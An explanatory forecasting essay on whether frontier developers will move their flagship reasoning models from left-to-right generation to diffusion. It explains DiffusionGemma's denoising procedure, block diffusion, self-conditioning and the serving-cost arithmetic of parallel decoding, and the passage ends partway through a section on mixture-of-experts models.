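# Will frontier reasoning models adopt diffusion or parallel decoding?

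## What is being forecast, and what would count as adoption

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives its answer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors sell such models for mathematics, programming, research and long office tasks. Nearly all of these models write text one small unit at a time, from left to right, settling each unit before starting the next. A diffusion language model instead starts with a block of random or blank positions and refines all of them together over several rounds, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. Google released an open model of this kind in June 2026, and the start-up Inception sells one.

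The forecast is about whether, and when, the leading developers will move their strongest reasoning models to diffusion. It helps to know fairly exactly what they would be moving away from, and to have a rule for deciding whether they have moved.

### How a reasoning model writes today

Language models read and write tokens, units of text roughly the size of a word or part of one. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, about 262,000 in the case of Google's DiffusionGemma. An autoregressive model produces each token conditioned on all the earlier ones, and it rests on an identity from probability theory. For a text *x* made of *L* tokens,

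$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The bar means "given". The probability of "the cat sat" is the probability that a text opens with "the", times the probability that "cat" follows "the", times the probability that "sat" follows "the cat". This identity is exact for any distribution over texts, so a developer loses nothing in principle by using it. The developer trains a network to estimate the distribution of the next token given the tokens before it, then samples from that estimate repeatedly to generate text.

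Each sampled token takes one forward pass, a run of the network from input to output. The pass yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A thousand tokens therefore take a thousand passes, which must run in sequence because the input to each pass includes the token drawn after the previous one.

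Serving software uses a KV cache to avoid much repeated work. When the network processes a token, it uses two sets of numbers from each earlier token, called keys and values. The keys determine how relevant the earlier token is, and the values carry the information to take from it. Earlier tokens never change, and their keys and values do not depend on later tokens, so these numbers stay the same for the rest of the run. The software stores them and computes new ones only for the newest token.

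To produce each token, the processor must read in the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the whole growing cache, but it does little calculation with them. Google's developer guide *DiffusionGemma* identifies this repeated loading as the main bottleneck on graphics processors. When a processor serves only one or a few users, the fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic, according to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026). Engineers call such work memory-bound, and it leaves the processor's calculating units partly idle. Serving many users in one batch spreads the time spent on each fetch across them, but it doesn't make any one user's text arrive sooner.

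A chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, goes through this same loop. The working helps because the model can use in line 40 a result it wrote in line 3, but it also takes time because each line depends on the lines before it. Google sells its Gemini 4 Hydrogen model with four selectable levels of thinking and warns that the higher ones use more tokens and add delay, as Diario TI's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* reports from the model card. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives an output limit of 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 1 million for Gemini 4 Argon. Most responses are far shorter, but at one token per pass, a response that reached Astra's limit would need 128,000 passes, one after another.

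Developers of closed models seldom publish how their flagships (their strongest general reasoning models) generate text. The blogger thezvi's summary of Argon's model card, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, mentions typical training methods and a chain of thought that people can read by default, but no generation method. We therefore have to infer that today's flagships are autoregressive. The inference seems safe, because the DiffusionGemma Team at Google DeepMind describes autoregressive models as dominant, and when Google has used diffusion for text, it has publicized that prominently.

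### Three meanings of "parallel"

Much confusion about this forecast comes from the word "parallel", which engineers and marketing departments apply to quite separate things.

Speculative decoding is already in use. A drafter that needs little compute proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. With the standard acceptance rule, the output has exactly the same distribution as if the main model had written it alone, so a user notices only the speed. The DiffusionGemma Team says a typical draft is 8 tokens long and each forward pass yields 3 to 6 tokens. Google's Gemma 4 models can run this way with multi-token prediction, in which a small attached module predicts the next several tokens.

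Diffusion changes how the model composes text. DiffusionGemma works on a canvas of 256 token positions that start as random tokens. In each denoising step (one pass of the network over the canvas), every position can draw on every other, including later ones, so a word near the end of the block can alter a word near its beginning until the block is final. A canvas takes about 12 steps on average. The output is no longer a sample from the autoregressive model that Google started from. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* reports that, in Google's own benchmarks, DiffusionGemma runs about three and a half times as fast as the Gemma 4 model of the same size but scores lower on every quality test. A developer can therefore add speculative decoding to a finished model, while switching to diffusion means training and evaluating a model that writes different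 text.

A response of 128,000 tokens fills 500 canvases of 256 tokens each. With 12 steps per canvas, plus one pass between canvases to store the finished block in the KV cache, generating it takes 6,499 sequential passes, or about 20 tokens per pass. Speculative decoding at 3 to 6 tokens per pass would need roughly 21,000 to 43,000 passes for the same length. The speedup is smaller than the ratio of these counts, because a pass over 256 positions requires much more computation than a pass for one.

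The remaining sense of "parallel" is running several chains at once, either by having many copies of a model work on one problem and keeping the best answer, or by dividing a job among agents. Kumari (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model*, describes several Hydrogen-powered agents working on different parts of a software project simultaneously. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) advertises a preview feature that coordinates a team of agents from a single prompt. Using several agents may finish a project sooner, but it does not count as adoption here if the underlying model is autoregressive, because each agent still writes its text from left to right.

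The term "parallel decoding" covers speculative decoding and diffusion, because both produce more than one token per forward pass. This forecast is only about diffusion.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The companies that count are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A company qualifies if its best general model ranks at or near the top of independent comparisons, and in late 2026 some of the five meet this criterion better than others. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, Hindustan Times' *Google’s Gemini Hydrogen is a considerable leap for lighter, workhorse AI models* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 50. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Argon on the same index when Argon came out, according to Engadget. The evidence at hand for xAI is limited to a cybersecurity benchmark,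 on which its Grok 4.7 tied with Astra and Argon for first place.

The list is a convention, and another company whose flagship reached the same range would join it. Inception does not qualify yet. It compares its newest model, Mercury 3, with GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GLM-5.3 Flash. TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce* classes these as light, responsive models, and they are smaller than their developers' flagships. Excluding Inception matters because it determines how far adoption has already gone.

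### Four levels of adoption

"Adoption" could mean anything from a research demonstration to a change across the whole industry. Four levels separate the possibilities:

1. A frontier developer releases a diffusion language model as an experiment.
2. A frontier developer serves one as a regular small or fast model, on the same footing as its other products.
3. One frontier developer's flagship writes its chain of thought by diffusion.
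4. Most flagships do so, which with five developers means at least three.

The main question concerns level 3. A fast model can be useful if it is quick and good enough, but people pay for a flagship because it solves problems that cheaper models cannot, so even a small loss of quality matters a lot. A developer could in principle skip levels and go straight from an experiment to a flagship. Because the generation method of a closed model is hard to establish from outside, a level counts as reached once the developer states or documents the method, and suspicion based on speed alone is not enough.

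Google has reached level 1, clearly with DiffusionGemma and arguably with Gemini Diffusion, a demonstration that Google DeepMind showed in 2025 but kept on its own servers. Google announced DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, *DiffusionGemma*, 2026), and anyone may download the weights and use them commercially. It has a thinking mode, in which it writes a reasoning trace by diffusion before it responds. Google calls the model experimental, and Android Authority's *DiffusionGemma is Google's fastest AI yet* (2026) describes it as a tool for developers and researchers rather than everyday users.

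Level 2, a regular small or fast product, is harder to judge. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026) lists the model as a hosted endpoint, so programmers can call it over the internet without owning a suitable processor. This doesn't meet the definition, because NVIDIA is a chip company hosting another company's open weights. Google adding diffusion to its own product line would meet it.

Gemini 4 Hydrogen is the natural place to look for diffusion in that product line. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it on 12 November as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks, the role a diffusion model would fill first. Google describes the capabilities and speed of Hydrogen and the other November models, Neon and Carbon, but doesn't mention diffusion. The model card details that Diario TI reports cover inputs, token limits and thinking levels, but not the generation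 method. According to Kumari, Google claims that Hydrogen completes tasks 2.5 times as fast as Gemini 3.8 Flash. That speedup can't settle whether Hydrogen uses diffusion, because writing fewer tokens per task, using a smaller network or improving speculative decoding could produce the same gain.

Google made diffusion the headline of its June release and would have had good reason to mention it again in November, so its silence then is weak evidence against adoption. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* page still offered that older model as an "experimental demo".

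For the other four developers, the best indication is the DiffusionGemma report's list of recent text diffusion models: Gemini Diffusion, Mercury, LLaDA, Seed Diffusion and Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion. None comes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The list dates from mid-2026, so it would not include a model launched quietly that autumn.

Inception released Mercury 3 in October. According to iXBT Live's *Inception представила Mercury 3*, it generates 1,068 tokens per second on Nvidia processors, accepts up to 1 million tokens of context and is sold through Inception's own service and three others. The performance figures are the company's own, but Mercury 3 is clearly a regular commercial product. Level 2 would already have been reached if Inception counted as a frontier developer. It doesn't under the definition used here, so level 2 had most likely not been reached by the end of November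 2026.

### Borderline cases

Current diffusion models still generate text partly in sequence. DiffusionGemma writes 256-token blocks one after another and cannot revise a block after moving to the next. A 128,000-token response would therefore be a sequence of 500 blocks, each dependent on those before it. Such block diffusion counts as diffusion here because the model generates the tokens within a block together. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) likewise includes block diffusion among the components of a real-world diffusion model.

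Suppose a flagship uses a small diffusion model to draft the next dozen tokens all at once. The flagship checks them in one pass, keeps those before the first failure, and replaces the one that failed. The developer could truthfully say that the flagship "uses diffusion", but this would not reach level 3. With exact checking, the chain of thought follows the flagship's own left-to-right distribution, and using a different drafter would change the speed but not that distribution. A developer might also loosen the check to accept draft tokens that the flagship rates as plausible. The text would then differ somewhat from what the flagship would have written alone, but this would not reach level 3 either, because the flagship would still check every token in order and could reject any of them.

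A model that can switch between diffusion and autoregressive decoding is harder to classify, and DiffusionGemma already can. Its weights can be loaded back into the original Gemma 4 architecture to generate text autoregressively, with scores between those of its diffusion mode and those of the unmodified Gemma 4. The DiffusionGemma Team suggests routing each request to one mode or the other according to its urgency and difficulty. Level 3 concerns the chain of thought, so a flagship that reasoned by diffusion would meet it even if it then wrote the final answer autoregressively. A flagship that used diffusion only for casual questions and worked through hard problems autoregressively would not.

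Many mixtures lie between those two, and developers may not publish the proportions. A workable test for adoption is whether the model generates most of its reasoning tokens by diffusion in the setting used for the developer's headline benchmark scores.

The same test applies when a system switches between two models. Google's Orchestrator feature has Carbon plan a programming job while Hydrogen edits the code and runs the tests. If a later version of Hydrogen wrote by diffusion, most of the tokens in the job might come from diffusion while Carbon still planned from left to right. That would be level 2, whatever the share of tokens. A developer could move much of its traffic to diffusion this way without changing its flagship.

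## How a diffusion language model writes a passage

A diffusion language model learns to repair damaged text, whereas an autoregressive model learns to predict the next token. To write a passage, the diffusion model starts with a block of pure noise and repairs it repeatedly. This section uses DiffusionGemma as its example because Google has published the model's full procedure, including the settings.

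### Learning to repair damaged text

To make a training example, software takes a clean stretch of text, corrupts some of its tokens and has the network predict the originals. DiffusionGemma uses uniform noise, in which a corrupted token becomes another token picked at random from the whole vocabulary. By the formula in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the probability that position *i* of the canvas holds token *v* after corruption is

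$$P(\text{position } i \text{ holds } v) = \begin{cases} \kappa_t + \dfrac{1-\kappa_t}{V} & \text{if } v \text{ is the original token} \\[6pt] \dfrac{1-\kappa_t}{V} & \text{if } v \text{ is any other token} \end{cases}$$

Here *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The noise level *t* runs from 0 for clean text to 1 for pure noise, while κ<sub>t</sub> falls from 1 to 0. The noising process keeps each token with probability κ<sub>t</sub> and otherwise replaces it with a random one, independently of the other tokens. The random token may be the same as the original, so the first line has an extra term.

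For each training canvas, Google drew *t* at random between 0 and 1 and corrupted each token with probability *t*. At *t* = 0.25, about 64 of the 256 positions hold random tokens. At *t* = 0.9, only about 26 of the original tokens survive. The network receives this canvas together with the clean text that precedes it, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$L = -(\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_{256})$$

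Here $q_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the original token at position *i*. The loss *L* is low when $q_i$ is high at every position. The network can use the canvas, the earlier text and its own previous predictions for the canvas. Nothing marks the random tokens, so the network also has to work out which tokens are original.

Most open diffusion language models use masked diffusion instead. Each token still survives with probability κ<sub>t</sub>, but otherwise it becomes a blank, a special mask token that never occurs in ordinary text. The network can therefore see which tokens were corrupted and only has to fill them in. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, point out that this is nearly how developers trained BERT, an older model that learned to fill in missing words. The main change is that the share of tokens replaced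 by blanks varies at random, from almost none to all. That prepares the network to start from a canvas of only blanks.

Masked diffusion also has a convenient formula for judging how probable a text is under the model. An autoregressive model gives that probability exactly, as the product of its next-token probabilities. A diffusion model could have reached the same text through an enormous number of different half-finished canvases, and adding up all those routes is impractical. Researchers therefore compute an evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that never exceeds the true log-probability:

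$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \mathbb{E}_{z_t}\left[\frac{1}{t} \log p_\theta(x \mid z_t)\right]$$

In this formula, *z<sub>t</sub>* is the partly blanked text, and the two averages are over the share of blanks, *t*, and over which tokens are blank. The factor 1/*t* adjusts for the share of blanks. When a tenth of the tokens are blank, the network is scored on only a tenth of the text, so the formula multiplies the score by ten.

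The choice of noise also affects whether a model can correct its mistakes. In standard masked diffusion, a position stays fixed once the model has filled it. The training examples never include a visible token that is wrong, so the network isn't trained to change one. Developers work around this by blanking some filled positions again during generation, or by further training the network to overwrite its own errors. A model trained with uniform noise can revise tokens without these workarounds. Kuleshov and colleagues say masked models typically train faster and predict text better, while uniform noise suits generation in few steps. Google, whose main goal was speed, chose uniform noise.

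### One canvas from start to finish

The network first processes the prompt once with causal attention, which means that each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, and the software stores the resulting keys and values in the KV cache. These steps are the same as in an autoregressive model. The software then fills a canvas with 256 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

In each denoising step, the same network runs over all 256 positions. This time each position can attend to the positions before and after it on the canvas, as well as to the cached prompt. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software sharpens these probabilities, making likely tokens likelier, with a setting called temperature that falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over the steps. It then draws one candidate token per position.

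To select which candidates to keep, the software then ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Starting with the most certain position, it accepts candidates until their combined entropy exceeds 0.1. It also keeps the candidate that takes the total over 0.1, so every step accepts at least one.

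The number of tokens accepted in each step rises steeply with the model's confidence. Suppose every position had only two possible tokens. If the likelier token had a probability of 99%, each position's entropy would be about 0.056 and the software would accept 2 tokens. At 99.9% it would accept 13, and at 99.99% it would accept 98. The software therefore tends to accept few tokens in early steps and many in late steps, when the model is more confident.

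Every position that misses the cut gets a fresh random token, even if its candidate was probably right. This keeps the canvas a mixture of plausible and random tokens, which is what the network learned to repair. A token that made the cut at one step can miss it at the next, because each step produces new probabilities for all 256 positions. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded which positions the software accepted across 600 DiffusionGemma outputs and found 4,524 such reversals. They were unevenly spread, with a median of 2 per output and none in 220 outputs. The paper wrongly describes DiffusionGemma as a masked model, but this doesn't affect the counts, which come from the software's record of accepted positions.

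The loop runs for at most 48 steps. It usually ends much sooner, because the software stops once the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most likely token at every position is the same as in the previous step. It then outputs those tokens. The overall average is about 12 steps per canvas, and harder problems take more. Google reports an average of 9.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 17.1 on competitive programming problems from Codeforces.

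Once the block is finished, the network processes it again with causal attention, and the software appends the new keys and values to the cache. The keys and values from the denoising steps are no use for later text, because the network computed them with two-way attention on a canvas that was still changing. The cycle then repeats with a new canvas of random tokens until the model produces its end-of-turn token.

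Google measured an average of 19.74 tokens per forward pass with this procedure over seven benchmarks. *One Block Ahead* (Shen, Ku and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA and Stanford, reports an average of 15.64 over ten benchmarks, but it used a different mix of tasks and also counted the pass that reads the prompt. "About 20" is a fair summary of Google's tests, but the average can be much lower on other workloads.

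Text within a canvas tends to appear in reading order, but not strictly. Asaria and colleagues compared each token's position with the step at which the software first accepted it, on a scale where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no relation. Mathematics, code, factual answers and open-ended prose scored between 0.43 and 0.60. Output in JSON, a rigid data format full of predictable brackets and labels, scored about zero. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked the model for two sentences on photosynthesis. At the first step, it already predicted end-of-text padding with near certainty at every position after the 55th, while most of the wording was still open. The finished answer was 50 tokens long.

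Google's report includes an arithmetic example where this freedom helps. The prompt asks for 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning after it. Gemma 4, writing from left to right without its thinking mode, answered −1, then worked out −25 and had to append a correction. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but changed it to −15 and then −25 as it filled in the reasoning, and finished in five steps. Google picked the example, and a model that reasons before it answers would avoid the problem anyway, but within a block a diffusion model can work out an answer and its reasoning together.

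### The guesses that pass between steps

The loop as described so far would lose information between passes. Suppose the network gives 60% to "sells" at some position and 40% to "sell". That is far too uncertain to accept, so the software puts a random token there. The next pass would then start without the information that the network had narrowed 262,000 candidates to two.

Self-conditioning closes the leak. A network represents each token by an embedding, a long list of numbers that it learns in training. After each step, the software averages the embeddings of all tokens at a position, weighted by their probabilities:

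$$s_i = \sum_{v=1}^{V} p_i(v)\, e_v$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token *v* at position *i*, and $e_v$ is that token's embedding. In the example, $s_i$ is 0.6 times the embedding of "sells" plus 0.4 times that of "sell". A small added module transforms this average, and the next pass combines the result with the embedding of the token then at that position. On the first pass there are no earlier guesses, so the signal is zero. The module has 7.8 million parameters, in a model of 25.2 billion.

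Training has to include this signal too, but a single corrupted canvas has no previous step to supply it. The network therefore makes one prediction from scratch and takes it back in as if it came from an earlier step. In Google's released fine-tuning code, half of the training examples get this signal and the other half get zeros, so that the model can work with or without it.

*Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) traces the method to the paper *Analog Bits* and describes it as a huge boost for the models that work on vectors throughout. Dieleman, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped develop several of those models, admits that nobody knows exactly why the method helps so much with text and so little with images. The method also bears on whether people can follow the model's reasoning, because the signal is a vector rather than a written word.

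### Why simultaneous choices can clash

Self-conditioning carries information from one step to the next, but it can't coordinate the choices made within a step. The software draws each position's token independently, from that position's own probabilities. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "she sell" where either "she sells" or "they sell" would be correct.

If two positions are still open and the rest of the sentence makes "she sells" and "they sell" equally likely, the network correctly gives "she" and "they" a probability of one half each at the first position, and "sells" and "sell" one half each at the second. But drawing the two words independently produces "she sell" or "they sells" half the time.

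| Phrase | Correct probability | Probability with independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| she sells | 50% | 25% |
| they sell | 50% | 25% |
| she sell | 0% | 25% |
| they sells | 0% | 25% |

The probabilities at each position are already perfect, so a better network would not help here. The software lacks information about how the word at one position depends on the word at another. An autoregressive model never has this problem, because it draws "she" first, then takes "she" as input on the next pass and gives nearly all the probability to "sells".

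A diffusion model can do the same by taking another step, and DiffusionGemma's entropy budget makes it do so. Each of the two positions has an entropy of about 0.69, far over the budget of 0.1. If these were the only two positions, the software would accept one of them, say "she", and put a random token in the other. On the next pass, the network would predict the other token with "she" in its input. The budget limits mismatches because the total entropy of a group of positions limits how strongly their tokens can depend on each other.

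Words accepted in the same step can still clash. If the odds were 99% for "she sells" and 1% for "they sell", the software would accept both draws at once, and they would clash about 2% of the time. Because the budget covers the whole canvas, a step can accept few risks of this size. A later step can also fix a mismatch such as "she sell", because the network then processes both words together.

The model doesn't always repair its mistakes. Engels and colleagues found canvases where a wrong answer was fixed in place before the reasoning had settled, and the model then had trouble changing it. They saw this most often when the correction needed a different number of tokens, so everything after it had to shift. *SetCommit (2026)* criticises a related weakness in masked models that accept the most confident positions first. These models don't check whether the chosen tokens fit together, and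 the choices tend to cluster in short spans whose surroundings are still unresolved.

Taking more steps is the surest way to reduce the error. A model that finished a canvas in a single step would draw all 256 tokens independently. Accepting one token per step would remove the error, but it would need as many passes as an autoregressive model, and each pass would take more computation. If DiffusionGemma always used its full 48 steps, it would average about 5 tokens per forward pass instead of 20.

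In Google's own tests, quality kept improving up to 192 steps per canvas after the first stage of training, which adapted Gemma 4's weights to denoising. At 192 steps, the model was settling little more than one token per step. When limited to 48 steps, it often repeated itself. A second stage combined reinforcement learning with sampler distillation, which trains a model to produce in a few steps what previously took many. Tokens per forward pass then rose from 5 to nearly 20, and scores on two hard benchmarks rose by 10 points on average. After this second stage, quality improved steadily up to 48 steps but very little beyond that.

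Distillation reduces the independence problem but doesn't remove it. According to Google, the second stage steadily lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, which lets it stop early. In the example, the model comes to favour "she sells" so heavily that it is unlikely to mix it with an alternative. This probably makes the output less varied. Dieleman warns that diffusion models make it unusually easy to trade variety for apparent quality, and that comparisons which ignore this can mislead. The finished model still shows traces of the problem, and Google says it will on rare occasions repeat a common word ("the the the") because it takes so few steps.

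### Why the larger models write in blocks

In principle, a diffusion model could refine an entire response at once, as the earlier masked models did. This approach has two practical problems. First, the developer must fix the length of the canvas before the model writes anything, although answers range from one word to many pages. Second, the KV cache stops working, because every position attends to every other. Changing one token alters the keys and values of all the rest, so the network has to recompute the whole text at each step.

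Block diffusion gets round both. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, divided the text into *B* blocks and combined the two ways of writing:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log p(x^b \mid x^{<b})$$

This is the autoregressive formula with blocks in place of tokens. The model writes each block $x^b$ by diffusion, given all the earlier blocks. It becomes an ordinary autoregressive model if each block is one token, and ordinary diffusion if a single block holds the whole text. The model can keep adding blocks until it has finished. Earlier blocks no longer change, so their keys and values stay valid. Several groups arrived at the idea separately, and the DiffusionGemma Team dates its version to an unpublished manuscript of June 2023.

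Developers have tried to make caching work without retraining. A model trained on whole texts can still fill them in block by block, as LLaDA and Seed Diffusion do. *Encoder-Decoder Diffusion Language Models for Efficient Training and Inference (2025)* explains that such models still need two-way attention over the full text, so their caches can only be approximate. *Fixed State, Long Reach (2026)* describes several of these caches, including one that keeps old keys and values and refreshes them at block boundaries. Training with blocks from the start makes the cache exact, but it requires a clean copy of the earlier text alongside the noisy block, so a straightforward implementation processes twice as many tokens.

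Kuleshov and colleagues compare three families of open models, all of which now generate text in blocks, with 16 tokens per block for NVIDIA's Nemotron models, 32 for LLaDA and 256 for DiffusionGemma. They say developers often choose the block size to keep the processor's calculating units busy. But when Shen and colleagues had DiffusionGemma fill blocks of 512 tokens, its speed fell by 41.4% and its accuracy also fell. Google had trained the model on blocks of 256, however, so a model trained on longer blocks might do better.

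A long chain of thought is therefore still written block by block, and the model can revise only the current block, a paragraph or two of text. DiffusionGemma writes an average of 6,445 tokens per problem on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and that many tokens require at least 26 canvases. If the model detects an error from the third canvas while writing the tenth, it has to correct it in the text that follows, as an autoregressive model would.

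Researchers are now trying to loosen this order. *Set Diffusion (2026)* replaces fixed blocks with flexible sets of positions, partly because fixed blocks prevent a model from filling a gap in the middle of a text. Shen and colleagues keep the blocks but denoise two neighbouring ones in each pass. The later block can draw on the earlier one but not the reverse, and it is already partly denoised when the earlier one is finished. Blocks still become final strictly in order. This method raised DiffusionGemma's output from 15.64 to 22.25 tokens per forward pass, but each pass took more computation, so actual speed rose by only 16.3%. Average accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points. The speedup depended on the self-conditioning signal. When the researchers withheld it from the later block until the earlier one was finished, the method ran 19.9% slower than the unmodified model.

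### Diffusion on vectors instead of tokens

Masked and uniform diffusion are both discrete, since each position always holds a specific token or a blank. Continuous diffusion works on the embeddings. Training gradually adds random noise to every number in every vector until nothing recognisable remains, and teaches a network to remove the noise. The cleaned vectors are converted back into tokens at the end. Image generators work in much the same way, but don't convert the result to words.

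Researchers tried this widely in 2022, but almost everyone stopped abruptly after 2023. Dieleman suggests, in an explanation he calls highly speculative, that ChatGPT shifted attention from elegant theory to raw performance, and that discrete diffusion looked closer to the autoregressive models researchers now wanted to match. Gulrajani and Hashimoto had also reported a discouraging result in May 2023, when they found that their continuous model, Plaid, was 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one.

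Rounding the final vectors to the nearest tokens also caused trouble. Real tokens occupy only scattered points in the space of possible vectors, and the DiffusionGemma Team notes that a half-cleaned vector can drift into the empty regions between them, where the nearest token may be unrelated to the sentence. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recover tokens from cleaned vectors in *CoDAR* and identified this rounding as a primary bottleneck.

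Interest in continuous models returned in 2026, and Dieleman thinks the main reason is that tokens chosen simultaneously can conflict. A discrete model that finishes in one step has to draw its tokens independently, however good the network is. A continuous model can instead learn a flow map, a function that turns the whole noisy canvas into finished text in one or a few steps. In theory, the random starting vectors then determine all the tokens jointly, so one starting canvas leads to "she sells" and another to "they sell", without separate draws that could produce "she sell". Dieleman cautions that real networks still have difficulty doing this in a single step.

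The extra computation needed to train diffusion models seems to have shrunk. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively* rebuilt Plaid with the architecture of recent discrete models and reports that the new version needs about 20 times the computation of an autoregressive model. Kuleshov and colleagues cite a factor of 16 from some studies of discrete diffusion, and say later work has improved on it. These figures come from separate experiments, so the fall from 64 to 20 only roughly measures progress. Dieleman sees no agreement yet on a standard recipe for continuous models, and attempts to scale them up are still under way. DiffusionGemma avoided most of the computation of training from scratch by starting from a finished autoregressive model.

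## When parallel generation lowers the cost of reasoning

A developer trains a model once but pays to run it for every request. Most of the running cost is processor time, so the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the processor finishes per second across all users. Each user notices only how fast their own text arrives. Diffusion can make one user's text arrive many times sooner, but it lowers the cost of a token only when the processor has few other requests to serve.

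### Why one request leaves a processor idle

A forward pass for one user is memory-bound because fetching the weights takes far longer than calculating with them. Fetching and calculation overlap, so the pass takes about as long as the slower of the two. Processing more token positions in the same pass adds calculation time but no fetching time. With enough positions, calculation becomes the slower step and the pass is compute-bound.

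*Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) describes this balance using arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations per byte moved. A processor's break-even intensity is its peak calculating speed divided by its memory bandwidth. When contexts are short, the intensity of autoregressive decoding grows with the number of simultaneous requests (the batch size), while that of block diffusion grows with the batch size times the block length. A diffusion model can therefore keep the processor busy with a single request, leaving little idle capacity for a second.

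An example shows how large the effect is. Take a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with 30 billion weights of one byte each (a number format called FP8). Run it on one Nvidia H100, which can read about 3.35 terabytes per second and perform about 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second. The figures below are an idealised calculation made for this comparison, not measurements. They assume that the chip reaches both peaks, and for now they ignore the KV cache. Each token position needs two operations per weight, so a pass over *T* positions by a model with *N* weights takes

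$$t = \max\left(\frac{N}{3.35\times10^{12}},\ \frac{2NT}{1.979\times10^{15}}\right) \text{ seconds}$$

For one token, fetching takes 9.0 milliseconds and calculating takes 0.03, so the calculating units are idle more than 99% of the time. The user gets 112 tokens per second. With 100 users, fetching still takes 9.0 milliseconds and calculating takes only 3.0, so one pass yields 100 tokens. Each user still gets 112 tokens per second, at a hundredth of the cost per token. Calculating takes as long as fetching when a pass processes 295 positions.

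Suppose the same model generates text by diffusion, with a canvas of 256 tokens, 12 denoising steps and one encoding pass that stores the finished block. It loads its weights 13 times for 256 tokens, about 20 times less often per token than an autoregressive model. But every pass computes all 256 positions, so the model does 13 times as much computation per token. One canvas fits just under the limit of 295 positions, so a single user gets almost the full twentyfold speedup. Two canvases exceed the limit, and from then on each extra user only slows down the others.

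| Simultaneous requests | Autoregressive, total tokens per second | Autoregressive, per user | Diffusion, total tokens per second | Diffusion, per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 112 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 8 | 890 | 112 | 2,540 | 320 |
| 23 | 2,570 | 112 | 2,540 | 110 |
| 100 | 11,200 | 112 | 2,540 | 25 |
| 295 | 32,900 | 112 | 2,540 | 9 |

Generating a million tokens takes two and a half hours of processor time for a lone autoregressive user and under eight minutes for a lone diffusion user. When 100 autoregressive users share the chip, a million tokens take a minute and a half. Diffusion therefore needs much less processor time per token when the chip has a single user, but autoregression needs less once the chip handles more than about 23 requests at the same time.

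The model's size and the length of the canvas both cancel out of the crossover, leaving only the number of denoising steps *S*:

$$B^* = \frac{295}{S+1}$$

DiffusionGemma averages 9.1 steps on school mathematics and 17.1 on competitive programming, which would put the crossover at 29 and 16 requests respectively. Diffusion therefore loses its cost advantage soonest on hard problems, which are what people buy a flagship model to solve. Training a model to finish in fewer steps extends the advantage, and a model that needed only four would stay cheaper up to 59 requests.

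### Long contexts favour diffusion

The KV cache changes this result, because users share the weights but not their caches. In every pass, the processor reads the cache of each request in the batch. Suppose 50 users of the model above each have a cache of 0.6 gigabytes. Together the caches are as large as the weights, so an autoregressive pass takes twice as long and total throughput halves. A diffusion model also reads each cache once per pass, but it generates about 20 tokens per reading.

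Let *k* be the size of one request's cache as a share of the weights. An autoregressive pass for *B* requests then takes 1 + *Bk* times as long. Diffusion pays in calculation instead, because all 256 positions attend to the whole context in every pass. If eight attention heads share each stored key and value, a common design, its calculation grows by a factor of 1 + 8*k*. Setting the two throughputs equal moves the crossover to

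$$B^* = \frac{22.7}{1 - 14.7k}$$

If each request's cache is 2% of the size of the weights, autoregression overtakes parallel generation at 32 requests instead of 23. At 4% it overtakes at 55, and above 6.8% it never does. For a model that stores about 120 kilobytes per token, 4% is roughly 10,000 tokens of context. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and only about 41 of these caches, so a single card would run out of memory before reaching 55 requests. Large services spread a model over many processors and can hold bigger batches.

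*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* makes the same argument without the numbers. Google's researchers expect the saving in cache reads to matter most for agents, whose contexts grow long, and they note that processors' computing speed has been growing faster than their memory bandwidth. They leave a test under realistic traffic to future work. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument needs that test because a flagship model that compresses its cache better would gain less.

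### Mixture-of-experts models gain less for one user

DiffusionGemma is a mixture-of-experts model rather than a dense one. Each layer holds many small networks called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. The model therefore loads far fewer weights when it writes one token at a time. When it processes several tokens together, it must load every expert that any of them needs (*MoE-Spec*, 2026).

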